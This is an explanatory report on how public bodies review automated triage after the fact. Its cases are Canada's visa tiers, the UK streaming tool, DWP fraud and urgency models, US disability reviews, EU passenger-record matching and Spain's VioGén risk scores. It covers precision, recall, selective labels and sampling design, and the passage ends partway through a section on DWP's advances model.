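# Reviewing automated triage decisions after the fact: what it can catch in public administration

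## What automated triage does and how it goes wrong

Automated triage uses software to sort cases by risk, complexity or urgency, which determines how much human attention each case gets. Public bodies apply it to visa applications, benefit claims, tax returns and messages from the public, usually because they receive more than staff can examine with equal care. A *flagged case* is one that the software sends for extra scrutiny or priority handling. A *passed case* is one that it does not flag, which then gets light scrutiny, ordinary handling or automatic approval. Some systems derive their rules from past decisions, while others use rules that officials wrote.

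Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) reports in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that its automation has assessed more than 7 million applications. Some cases will go wrong at that scale, and public bodies commonly rely on *ex post review* to correct them, meaning any check made after the software has sorted a case or after an official has decided it. An *ex ante control* takes place before a system handles real cases. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes one from 2018, when Canada's National Research Council assessed the method behind IRCC's tool for sorting visa applications before IRCC launched it. How much an ex post review can find depends on what the sorting did to the case and on what remained in the file afterwards.

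### One application through the Canadian visa tool

A woman in India who visited Canada six years ago and wants to go again needs a temporary resident visa, or visitor visa. Under Canadian law, she must be both eligible and admissible. *Eligibility* means meeting the requirements of the visa, including that she will leave when her permitted stay ends. *Admissibility* means that there are no grounds for keeping her out, such as security, criminality or health. IRCC began using software to sort online applications from China and India in 2018, and IRCC (2022) announced the extension of the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

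The system first checks her application against "officer rules", which experienced visa officers wrote. Nalbandian describes these rules using official documents and interviews with public servants. The rules pick out features that suggest ineligibility or a security problem, or that call for another document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. An application with such a feature goes straight to an officer. The others go through "model rules", which software derived from earlier visa decisions. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a lawyer's summary of papers released under access-to-information law, describes the model rules as a decision tree, in which a series of either-or splits sorts each application into a class of likely approvals or likely refusals.

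The software sorts each application into one of three tiers. The standard example of Tier 1 is a returning traveller with a good record, whose eligibility the software approves without an officer reviewing it. Tiers 2 and 3 hold applications of medium and high complexity, and an officer decides their eligibility in the ordinary way. The software never refuses an application or recommends refusal. In every tier, an officer still checks admissibility and makes the final decision. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system makes the eligibility assessment of non-complex files 87% faster. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) describes three models that still work this way, for China, India and the rest of the world.

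The officer who receives the woman's file can overturn the software's finding. At the time of Nalbandian's study, however, officers were told not to revisit eligibility in Tier 1 unless the admissibility check or the passport turned up something that affected it. IRCC's safeguard was a blind test. Each day it sent 10% of Tier 1 applications to officers who did not know that the model had approved them, then compared the two results. Up to February 2020, they agreed 99% of the time. That is good consistency, but the model had learned from officers' decisions, so an error that officers habitually make would not show up as a disagreement. The test also provided no information about applicants whom the software had wrongly placed in Tier 2 or 3, because the sample came only from Tier 1.

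### How a sorting step can settle a case

Some triage software sorts cases by *risk*, meaning the estimated chance that something is wrong with them. For example, between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, ran a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red using data on known immigration abuses. Sorting by *complexity* estimates how much work or expertise a case will need. In IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, one example of a less complex case is a study permit application from someone under 21 with all the documents and nothing adverse on file. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) applies the same idea to family reunion visas. Sorting by *urgency* determines the order in which cases are handled, but not how closely they are examined.

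These labels overlap in practice. IRCC describes its visa tiers in terms of complexity, while the papers that Meurrens Law summarises describe low, medium and high risk. An application may well count as complex because something in it looks suspicious.

In Tier 1 of the Canadian tool, sorting clearly settles the outcome, since the software decides eligibility and an officer rarely reopens that decision. Its influence on flagged cases is harder to determine. The best figures come from *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), by David Bolt, then the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration. In January and February 2017, officers at the Croydon office granted 96% of the 13,560 visit visa applications rated green, 81% of the 3,662 rated amber and 49% of the 6,421 rated red.

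The gap alone proves little, because a tool that predicted well would produce the same gap even if every officer ignored the colours. Bolt's worry that the tool might become a "de facto decision-making tool" was based more on officers' working conditions. Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 green applications a day but only 25 red ones, which allowed six minutes for each green application and eighteen for each red one in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Managers had to check decisions that went against the colour, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one, but not decisions that matched it. They therefore did not have to check green applications that were granted, which made up more than half of all the visit decisions in those two months. Bolt saw a danger of confirmation bias in this arrangement, since an officer who expects a case to be sound may look less hard for evidence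 that it is not. When his inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to cite the colour in their defence.

The Home Office rejected the conclusion, replying that officers had to carry out a range of assessments on every application, whatever its stream, before deciding it. Officers granted nearly half of the red applications, which the tool rated most doubtful, and this gives the reply some support. A later inspection, reported by the immigration-law service EIN, also found that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. The reply is weaker for green applications, because six minutes and no second check leave an officer little chance to discover that the software was wrong.

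Canada tries to limit the tool's influence on officers by withholding information from them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analysed the immigration department's impact assessment, a published questionnaire about the tool's risks, which states that officers see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis of a file. An officer who has to decide eligibility from scratch can still guess that the software probably did not approve it, and the department (IRCC) trains its staff that a missing automatic approval is no reason to refuse. Officers may also have little time to form their own view. An immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* points to internal figures suggesting that they spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application.

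Whether sorting counts as deciding has legal consequences. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says that a tool needs no impact assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client, and several tools that only assign files to officers are exempt on that basis. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian immigration firm, objects that the line between "operational" and "decisional" has blurred because such tools influence which files come first and how information reaches the officer. Given the Croydon figures, the objection is plausible wherever the label also sets the time available for a file.

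### Flagged or passed, rightly or wrongly

Every sorted case falls into one of four cells. It was either flagged or passed, and it either needed the extra attention or did not. A *wrongly flagged case* got scrutiny or priority that it did not need. A *missed case* passed although the software should have flagged it. Two ratios summarise the cells:

- **Precision** is the number of rightly flagged cases divided by all flagged cases.
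- **Recall** is the number of rightly flagged cases divided by all cases that should have been flagged, including the missed ones.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published precision and recall figures for a tool that looks for signs of risk of harm in messages from people on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the software searches each message for certain words and phrases, gives each a weight, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a set threshold, the software adds a red flag to the case manager's screen. In 2024 its precision was 15.3%, meaning that only about 15 of every 100 flagged messages were urgent. Its recall was 79.7%, so about 20 of every 100 urgent messages got no flag.

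The tool handles around 2 million messages a month. Suppose that one message in a hundred is urgent, which is roughly the proportion in the data that DWP used to build the model. (The real share may be lower, because those data held only a sample of the non-urgent messages.) A month would then look like this:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 15,900 rightly flagged | 88,200 wrongly flagged |
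| **Passed** | 4,100 missed | 1,891,800 rightly passed |

On these numbers the software sorts about 95% of messages correctly. A tool that flagged nothing would score 99%, because overall accuracy is a poor guide when the thing sought is rare. Low precision is less worrying than missed messages, since a wrong flag only leads a case manager to read an ordinary message early, while a missed message may come from someone in danger. DWP could catch more urgent messages by lowering the threshold, but this would also produce more wrong flags, and with too many the flag would no longer help staff choose what to read first. Case managers still read unflagged messages in the normal course of work, so a miss means a slower response. Before the tool, staff flagged messages by hand, which took over 24 hours.

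True recall may well be lower than 79.7%. Calculating recall requires a count of all urgent messages, but DWP's count came from specialist staff who had flagged only messages containing particular key words. An urgent message without those words could enter the data as non-urgent, and the department lists these same flags as its test data. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where the true answer is known only for the cases that someone chose to examine.

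A correct flag is also harder to define in visa sorting. IRCC has a similar tool for visitor records, and it expects officers to approve most of the applications that this tool does not classify as routine. Those approvals do not show that the flags were wrong, because an application can need an officer's judgement and still be approved. Counting every approved application as a wrong flag therefore understates precision, while counting every flag as justified because an officer found something to do overstates it.

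### Inappropriate outcomes and the traces they leave

An *inappropriate outcome* is a result that is legally or factually wrong, unjustifiably unequal, or harmful through delay or burden even if the final decision is correct. It can occur without a sorting error. For example, the software may flag a case correctly, and the officer may then refuse it for a bad reason.

Wrong refusals are the easiest errors to trace, because the applicant receives written grounds and has a motive to dispute them. One post in the online discussions that Das and colleagues studied was about a man who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had declared C$1,500 for it. He was refused on the ground that his assets were insufficient. A reviewer could check that ground against the documents, but it is much harder to establish what part automated sorting played. Yameena Ansari, a lawyer interviewed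 by New Canadian Media, says that the records available to applicants contain no simple notation of whether automated triage had a role.

Wrong approvals seldom draw complaints, and they can also be poorly documented. In the UK system that Bolt inspected, guidance told officers who granted a green application to rely on a written note and keep no copies of the supporting documents. A reviewer who later doubted the grant would have had nothing to check the note against. Some wrong approvals come to light through later events, such as a visitor breaching the conditions of the visa. Nalbandian reports that IRCC therefore tracks adverse behaviour among the people it admits.

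Needless investigation produces a lot of paperwork but no sign of error. Amber and red applications in the UK could lead to document checks, calls to employers and interviews with sponsors. Croydon staff told Bolt that the temporary deletion of one question from the tool once turned some normally green applications amber, which meant extra work on each. Such an applicant's file would show a careful inquiry and, most likely, a correct grant. Only someone who knew about the missing question could tell that the inquiry had no basis.

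A case file records a delay only as two dates, without its cause. Das and colleagues quote a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for a birth in November. After an earlier refusal, she was unsure whether to apply at once or wait until the following year. A visa granted in December would be correct but of little use to her. Official statistics can also hide delay. Staff in the UK could remove an application from the figures on processing times by marking it "complex". Bolt's inspectors judged that Croydon had done this improperly in 33 of the 88 cases in one such category in January 2017. DWP's message tool leaves a better record, because case managers can add a flag that the software failed to give, and each correction records a miss.

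An unequal burden can be detected only by comparing many files. If applicants of one nationality are put in the slow stream more often than others in similar circumstances, each file may still look regular. Challengers made this kind of complaint about the UK streaming tool. They alleged that its treatment of certain nationalities breached the Equality Act, and the government undertook to redesign the system, as EPIC's *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm* records. The tool went out of use on 3 August 2020. In *Visas*, the minister Seema Malhotra (2024) told Parliament that neither the tool nor the complexity routing that replaced it used artificial intelligence.

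### Who reviews

Line managers recheck some of their own staff's decisions, often before the applicant hears the result. Quality teams draw samples and decide the cases again, as IRCC did each day with a tenth of its Tier 1 cases. Tribunals hear appeals against adverse decisions, and many can replace the decision with their own. Auditors and inspectors such as Bolt examine how a whole operation performs, and can ask for files that nobody has complained about. Ombudsmen investigate complaints of poor administration, including delay, and can usually recommend a remedy but not impose one. Courts decide whether a decision was lawful. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that in Canada this requires a fair process and a decision that is justified, transparent and intelligible.

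If Canada refuses an application, the applicant can challenge the refusal by asking the department to reconsider or by applying to the Federal Court. But Ansari told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge the tier in which the software placed the application.

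## When the review takes place: before effect, soon after, or on challenge

An authority can review a case at three points after triage. *Review before effect* takes place after an official or the software has decided the case but before the authority acts on the decision. *Follow-up review* takes place soon afterwards, usually within days or weeks, and on the authority's own initiative. *Review on challenge* begins when the person affected complains or appeals. People who challenge a Canadian visa refusal, for example, do so after the refusal has taken effect, and sometimes after the date of their planned trip. An earlier check might have spared them the loss, but it would also have delayed applicants whose decisions were right.

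### What a reviewer can know and undo at each point

In a review before effect, the reviewer normally works from the same file as the first decision-maker. The reviewer can then catch a misread document or a misapplied rule, but is less likely to notice that the file is incomplete, because nothing has happened yet to expose the gap. Everyone whose decision is held back has to wait, including those whose decision was right, though the wait can be short. The median delay from checks on UK benefit advances is one day. The authority can still undo almost everything at this stage, since it has not yet paid out any money or turned anyone away. The review protects public funds when the authority holds back awards, and applicants when it holds back refusals.

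Follow-up review delays nobody, because the decision has already taken effect. The reviewer can also see the decision's first consequences, such as a new threat or an unpaid rent bill, and can ask the person about them. It can reach people who never complain, including those in missed cases, provided that the authority reviews passed cases. However, some harm happens before the review, and not all of it can be reversed. A benefits office can restart a payment after two weeks, but a traveller stopped at an airport may already have missed the flight.

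A reviewer who hears a challenge often has the most information, because the person affected can explain errors in the file and supply new evidence, but this review also involves the longest wait. In the United States, the average processing time for disability claims at the hearing stage fell to 265 days in fiscal 2025, the lowest in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. An authority can pay arrears after nine months and a court can award compensation, but neither can undo the delay.

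Review on challenge protects only people who know that something went wrong and have the means to object. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, by Ferrari Zumbini, compares the law of several countries and finds a shared core of safeguards, including human supervision of automated results and the ability to contest them. She puts transparency first, since people cannot contest what they do not understand. France, for example, requires public bodies to tell people when an individual decision rests on automated processing. Such a duty helps someone whose claim an authority has refused, but it may do nothing for a person whom software has placed in a slower queue if the authority does not regard the sorting as a decision.

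### How much harm a review can avert

A simple product shows how timing interacts with the other parts of a review:

**share of harm averted = share of wrong cases reviewed × share recognised as wrong × share of the harm still reversible**

The recognised share is a share of the wrong cases that someone reviewed, and the reversible share is a share of the harm in cases that the reviewer recognised as wrong. The formula treats all wrong cases as equally harmful and assumes that the authority corrects every error it recognises, so its result is optimistic. Because the formula multiplies the shares, the result cannot exceed the smallest one.

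Suppose a benefits office wrongly withholds a payment from 1,000 people (the numbers here are invented). Of these, 400 challenge the decision, and the reviewer recognises the error in half of their cases. Back payment repairs 80% of the harm in those cases, but not the rest, such as late fees and weeks without enough food. The review therefore repairs 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% of the total harm.

Now suppose that a visa office wrongly refuses 1,000 people who want to attend a birth, a wedding or a funeral. The same number challenge the decision as before, and the reviewer recognises errors just as well. But nearly all the events have passed by the time a reviewer grants the visa, so only 5% of the harm is still reversible. The share of harm averted falls to 1%.

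The visa office could instead check a tenth of its refusals before sending them out. The table adds this option.

| Invented example | Wrong cases reviewed | Recognised as wrong | Harm still reversible | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment withheld, review on challenge | 40% | 50% | 80% | 16% |
| Visa refused, review on challenge | 40% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Visa refused, review before effect | 10% | 50% | 95% | 4.75% |

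The early check reaches a quarter as many of the wrongly refused applicants but averts nearly five times as much harm. But if the benefits office made the same switch, replacing its reviews on challenge with an early check of one case in ten, it would avert at most 5% of the harm instead of 16%. An early check is therefore most valuable where harm quickly becomes permanent, while a late review that reaches many people can do better where money repairs most of the damage.

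The formula leaves out the harm that the review causes. Holding a correct approval for a week could make someone miss the wedding, while holding a correct refusal does little damage because the applicant was not going to travel anyway.

### US disability awards: a check before payment

The US Social Security Administration runs the largest of the early checks described here. It sends disability benefit claims to state agencies, whose staff decide whether the claimant is disabled. It then reviews many of the awards before they take effect. People make the original decisions, and software sorts them for review.

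Section 221(c) of the Social Security Act requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the awards that states make under the disability insurance programme. Section 1633(e), added by a 2005 law, sets the same minimum for adults who qualify for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money. The agency uses a predictive model to draw a random sample from the awards most likely to be incorrect, according to its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026). An older agency instruction (2006) describes a hold on awards made at hearings. The claimant's record carried a "DO NOT PAY" message, which staff removed once the reviewing office agreed with the award.

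The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the latest published results, for fiscal year 2024. The agency reviewed 354,496 awards, 51.3% of the total. It returned 14,616 of them to the states for correction and projected that 5,707, or 1.6% of the awards reviewed, would become denials. It put the cost of these reviews, plus a small number of reviews of people already on benefits, at $74 million and the lifetime savings to federal programmes at $919 million, or about $12 for every dollar spent.

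This is a very good return by the agency's own measure, and the timing probably explains part of it. Stopping an unpaid award costs the agency nothing, whereas it would have to reclaim a wrong payment from someone who may have spent it. But the agency also held about 62 awards for each one it changed, and it does not count the claimants' waiting time as a cost.

The results look less certain once appeals are counted. The agency expects only 3,143 of the 5,707 new denials to stand after all appeals, and the other 45% to become awards. The reviewers were not necessarily wrong in each of those cases, since a claimant may bring new evidence or become more ill in the meantime. Still, each of these people won an award, lost it before the first payment and then had to appeal to get it back.

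The legal duty covers only favourable decisions, so a claimant wrongly denied by a state agency is not guaranteed a review. The Social Security Administration does review some denials, using a statistical model to find medical denials that are likely to be wrong, but these reviews are discretionary and their number varies by state. States must correct the errors that reviewers find, but those errors do not count against their official accuracy scores. Most people wrongly denied by a state therefore depend on their own appeal.

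There is a reasonable argument for treating awards and denials differently, since wrong awards, like wrong visa approvals, seldom draw complaints. The argument is weaker where many denied claimants are too ill, poor or discouraged to appeal, as will be the case in a disability programme. The agency's measure of success does not help these claimants either, because its annual report counts changing an award to a denial as a saving and would count the reverse as an expense.

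### Air passengers: a human check of every match

The European Union requires an early check for the opposite purpose, to protect people whom software has flagged. Under its directive on passenger name records, airlines pass booking data to a national unit that looks for links to terrorism and serious crime. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria officials set in advance. *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, a legal commentary, cites the articles that require a person to review each positive match individually.

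*Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in case C-817/19, arose from a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the national law implementing the directive. The Court left the directive in force but interpreted it strictly, requiring more from the human check than a person's presence. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that member states must give reviewers clear, precise and objective criteria for verifying a match. People affected by a match must also be able to decide, with full knowledge of the relevant facts, whether to go to court. The ruling thus connects review before effect with review on challenge, because the early check must leave the person with enough information to contest the result.

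The judgment also reports that, in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people matched by the software had been matched incorrectly. Without this human check, the police could have stopped or questioned several innocent travellers for each one who deserved a closer look, and many of them would have missed a flight before anyone noticed the mistake.

A high rejection rate is some evidence that the reviewers examined the software's matches and did not simply approve them. The rate is less informative about the matches they kept. Reviewers kept a match when they thought the authorities should take a closer look, which is far from showing that the traveller had committed a crime.

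Travellers whom the software does not match get no such check, because the duty to review applies only to positive matches. In the formula, the share of wrong cases reviewed is therefore 100% for wrongly flagged travellers and zero for missed ones. Most unmatched travellers are better off left alone, but if the software misses a human trafficker, no reviewer will open the file, and the trafficker's victims will suffer from the error.

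The Court made it harder to look for such cases later by cutting the time authorities may keep ordinary travellers' data from five years to six months. It had a good reason, since the shorter period protects the privacy of people whom nothing connects to a crime. But the booking data that could show what the software missed may be deleted before the case comes to light.

### VioGén: when a missed case may end in death

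Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his current or former female partner again. The Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes how it works. A police officer answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. The software turns the answers into a score, which helps to determine what protection the woman gets. If the score is high, police patrol near her home and track the man's movements, while if it is low, she gets mainly follow-up calls.

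Between 2007 and the time of the investigation, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain, and VioGén had scored 247 of them. The ministry declined to disclose those scores, so the Times used reports from a judicial agency, which gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Less serious misses are much more common. By the ministry's figures, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score have reported further harm.

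The scores may have some predictive value, even though 55 of the 98 killings were in cases scored in the lowest categories. About 83% of active cases in 2024 were in those categories, so if the scores were unrelated to danger, roughly 83% of the killings should have been there too. The actual share was 56%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years. It may also understate how well the scores predict danger, since police protection probably prevented some killings among women with higher scores. Still, a review confined to women with high scores would have missed more than half of these deaths.

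The ministry replied that the risk scores given to women who were later killed do not give an accurate picture of the system. Some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. The ministry also argued that killings are too rare to predict well, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed. It cited a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15% as evidence that the system works.

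Some of this is persuasive. The 0.03% amounts to one killing for every 3,300 or so reported victims, and police could not give them all round-the-clock protection to prevent it. An old score is also a poor guide to the risk from a new partner. But the ministry has not released the data on all 247 women, which would show how often these explanations apply. The fall in repeat attacks is harder to interpret because there is no comparison group of similar women without VioGén. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told the Times that its effectiveness remains unclear.

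All three kinds of review exist in VioGén, and each has failed in at least one case. First, a police officer can override the score before it determines the woman's protection. Officials told the Times that officers accept the score about 95% of the time. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports the same figure from a 2014 study, so the current rate may be different.

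Police also have to reassess each case after a set period, which is shorter for higher scores, so a score that is too low delays the review that might correct it. The BBC describes a woman named Lina, whom VioGén rated at medium risk in January 2025. Her follow-up was due within 30 days; at high risk, it would have been due within a week. Three weeks after she went to the police, she died in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner.

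New information can arrive before the scheduled review date. Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police near Madrid in January 2022 and received a low score. She obtained a restraining order a few days later, but her family and friends told the Times that he largely ignored it, moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. The threats should have led someone to question the score, but when her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report.

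Courts decide on restraining orders separately, so a judge can provide another check, but this adds protection only if the judge examines the evidence independently. After VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman at negligible risk in 2016, she went to court the next day with a swollen black eye. The judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Other judges rely less on the score. Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women with low scores.

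The authorities have since changed the tool. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set out a new protocol for assessing and managing risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), another New York Times article, reports that the new version, VioGén 2, can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Police must also enter more information, and some victims receive personalised protection plans. Officials said the changes were part of a long-planned update.

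The new labels have not moved many women out of the lowest category. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that VioGén had 106,992 active cases at the end of October 2026, of which 89,541, or 84%, were at low risk. Only 1,046 were at high or extreme risk. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms for this reason. A 1% share does not by itself prove an error, because nobody knows how many women face that degree of danger. The ministry also marks cases with signs of potentially lethal violence separately from the general score, and there were 14,037 of those.

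Partners or former partners killed 47 women in Spain in 2026 up to 23 November. Thirteen of them had reported violence before, and eight had restraining orders in force when they died. A better score might not have saved those eight, since the orders had already failed to keep the men away. Most of the 47 had made no earlier report, so there was probably no score to review.

After-the-fact review can help a woman with the wrong score only while she is alive. A new threat or a breach of a restraining order should therefore lead to an immediate reassessment, whatever date the original score set. Police would also need to reassess women with low scores, who make up most of the caseload, and this takes staff. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, according to a police union quoted in the Times. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de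 violencia de género están saturadas* that the specialist units that assess victims are overloaded or do not exist yet, although the prosecutor who coordinates work on violence against women considers VioGén 2 a good tool.

A later review can also establish responsibility. In 2020 Escarraman's family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her. Deaths can also provide evidence for improving the tool. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the Interior Ministry is preparing a new protocol with additional risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. Such an analysis needs a comparison with women whose partners did not attack them again, because a feature that appears in most killings may be just as common in other cases. The next government will have to put the protocol into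 effect.

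## Which cases are selected for review

The EU's rules on air passengers require a person to check every traveller flagged by software, but nobody has to check the rest. Many authorities similarly choose flagged cases for review, because those are the most likely to contain a problem. This finds errors efficiently, but the authorities cannot tell how many they have missed.

### Selective labels

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims in a year (the numbers are invented). Software flags 10,000 of them, and staff examine every flagged claim and confirm a problem in 3,000. The *hit rate*, meaning the share of flagged cases in which scrutiny confirms the suspected problem, is 30%. The other 7,000 claims were wrongly flagged. Nobody examines the 90,000 passed claims, so the office's knowledge looks like this:

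| | Problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| **Passed** | unknown | unknown | 90,000 |

The passed claims in the second row aren't labelled "problem" or "no problem", so the office can calculate precision, which in this example is the same as the hit rate, but not recall. The hit rate is 30% whether the software caught every problem (if no passed claim contains one) or only about 3% of them (if every passed claim does).

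An office that judges its software by the hit rate alone could decide to flag only the 1,000 most suspicious claims. That would probably raise the hit rate, but the office would miss most of the problems it used to catch. If the office also trains the next version only on examined claims, a new type of fraud that the current version passes will never appear in the training data, and the next version will probably pass it too.

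### What statistics can recover without opening more files

The office could estimate the missing labels from examined claims with similar records. If 5% of examined claims from self-employed parents contain a problem, it might assume the same share for unexamined claims from self-employed parents. This works only if examined and unexamined claims with the same recorded data are equally likely to contain a problem.

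That assumption fails when officers choose cases using information that is not in the data. Suppose 200 claims look identical in the data. An officer examines 50 of them because the claimants sounded evasive on the phone, and finds a problem in 20, or 40%. Applying that rate to the other 150 claims gives 60 more problems. But those claimants answered readily, and the true number might be 15. Nobody recorded how the calls went, so the data fit both numbers equally well, and a more sophisticated model of the same data would not help.

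If software alone decides which claims to examine, officers' impressions play no part, but staff examine every claim above the score threshold and none below it. No examined claim resembles the low-scoring ones, so the office has to extrapolate from suspicious claims to ordinary-looking ones. Fraud that the software does not recognise would be among the ordinary-looking claims.

Comparing lenient and strict officials can reveal some of what would have happened in refused cases. A visa authority, for example, learns whether someone overstays only if it admits them. Suppose two officers each decide 1,000 randomly allocated applications. The lenient officer grants 900, and 45 of those visitors overstay, while the strict officer grants 700, and 21 overstay. Because the two caseloads are alike, the 200 extra grants account for about 24 extra overstays, a rate of 12%. So among applicants whom only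 the strict officer would refuse, about 88% would leave on time if admitted.

Researchers studying bail in the United States, where courts see only how released defendants behave, turned this idea into a method called contraction. They start with the cases of the most lenient judges, for which most outcomes are known. They then work out what would have happened if a model had detained some of the people those judges released.

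The comparison works only if cases are assigned to officers almost at random, and if the strict and lenient officers agree on what counts as risky but differ in how much risk they accept. It also gives no information about the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. Where software passes cases without an officer looking at them, there may be no strict and lenient officers to compare, in which case the authority has to check some of the passed cases.

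### Random, stratified and risk-targeted checks

A *control sample* consists of cases drawn at random, including passed ones, which staff examine in full to measure what the software gets wrong. Suppose that 2% of the 90,000 passed claims, or 1,800, are wrong, though the office does not know this. It draws 500 of them at random and finds about 10 errors. The usual formula for the uncertainty, at 95% confidence, is:

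**margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)**

*p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of cases checked. With *p* at 0.02 and *n* at 500, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the office can estimate that between about 700 and 2,900 passed claims are wrong. (With so few errors the formula is only approximate, and more exact methods give a slightly higher range.) Combined with the 3,000 problems found among flagged claims, that estimate puts recall between 51% and 81%, whereas before the check it could have been anything from 3% to 100%.

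The same check is nearly useless for correcting errors, because it fixes only about 10 of the 1,800 wrong claims. The formula does not include the size of the caseload, so 500 random checks measure an error rate about as well among 9 million cases as among 90,000. But the share of errors they correct is the share of cases checked, here about 0.6%. To correct half the errors, the office would have to check 45,000 cases at random.

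When a sample contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. Statisticians use the *rule of three* instead. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, again at 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 300 claims therefore means the rate is probably below about 1%. Among 90,000 passed claims, that could still leave almost 900 people with a wrong result.

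If the office knows where errors are likely to be, it can find more of them with the same number of checks. For example, 10,000 of the passed claims might have fallen just short of the threshold, and 10% of these might be wrong, compared with 1% of the other 80,000. A *risk-targeted* check would take all 500 claims from the borderline group. A *stratified* check divides the claims into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each.

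| How the office picks 500 passed claims | Errors found | Estimated error rate, all passed claims |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 90,000 | about 10 | 2%, plus or minus 1.2 points |
| 250 at random from each stratum | about 27 | 2%, plus or minus 1.2 points |
| All from the borderline group | about 50 | none, because nobody checked the other 80,000 |

The stratified check does well on both counts, but only if the office weights the results correctly. About 27 of the 500 sampled claims, or 5.5%, had errors. That rate is far too high as an estimate for the whole caseload because half the sample came from a small group with many errors. The office must multiply each stratum's error rate by that stratum's share of all passed claims and add the results: 10% × 1/9 + 1% × 8/9 = 2%.

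### How the UK checks its model for benefit advances

The UK has an unusually well-documented control sample. Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Advances became a target for fraud after online applications opened. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in 2020 that there had been around 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months.

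In 2021, the department began using a machine-learning model to look for such claims. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, describes how the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent from details of the claim and the outcomes of past requests. If the model rates a request as high risk, an employee reviews the information and approves or declines the request before any money is paid. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), this was the only machine-learning model the department had deployed, and four more were in development or testing.

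The department also sends employees a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk. The employees do not see a risk rating and are not told that the model generated the referral. The department does this to guard against confirmation bias and to monitor false negatives (missed cases), according to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025).

The British sample is better designed than many because it hides the rating and covers both flagged and passed requests. At Croydon, visa officers saw the colour that the streaming tool had given each application, so a high refusal rate for red ones might have resulted from the colour itself. Canada's blind test hid the model's finding but drew only on Tier 1. But like most such checks, the British sample counts a referral as correct if the employee refuses payment, so any mistakes employees make also affect the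 measurement.

The checks delay some payments to honest people. The median delay was zero days (payment on the day of the request) for requests that no fraud control picked out, and one day for requests that the model rated as high risk and an employee then approved. Other fraud controls also cause a median delay of one day. The median gives little information about the longest waits, though, and an extra day matters more to someone who asked for the advance to buy food.

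### What "2.9 times more effective" means

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective than the random sample at identifying fraudulent advances. The department calculates this figure by dividing the share of high-risk requests that employees confirmed as fraudulent by the corresponding share in the sample. The figure's meaning depends on the makeup of that sample, which the department's statistical annex describes as a random sample of low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones.

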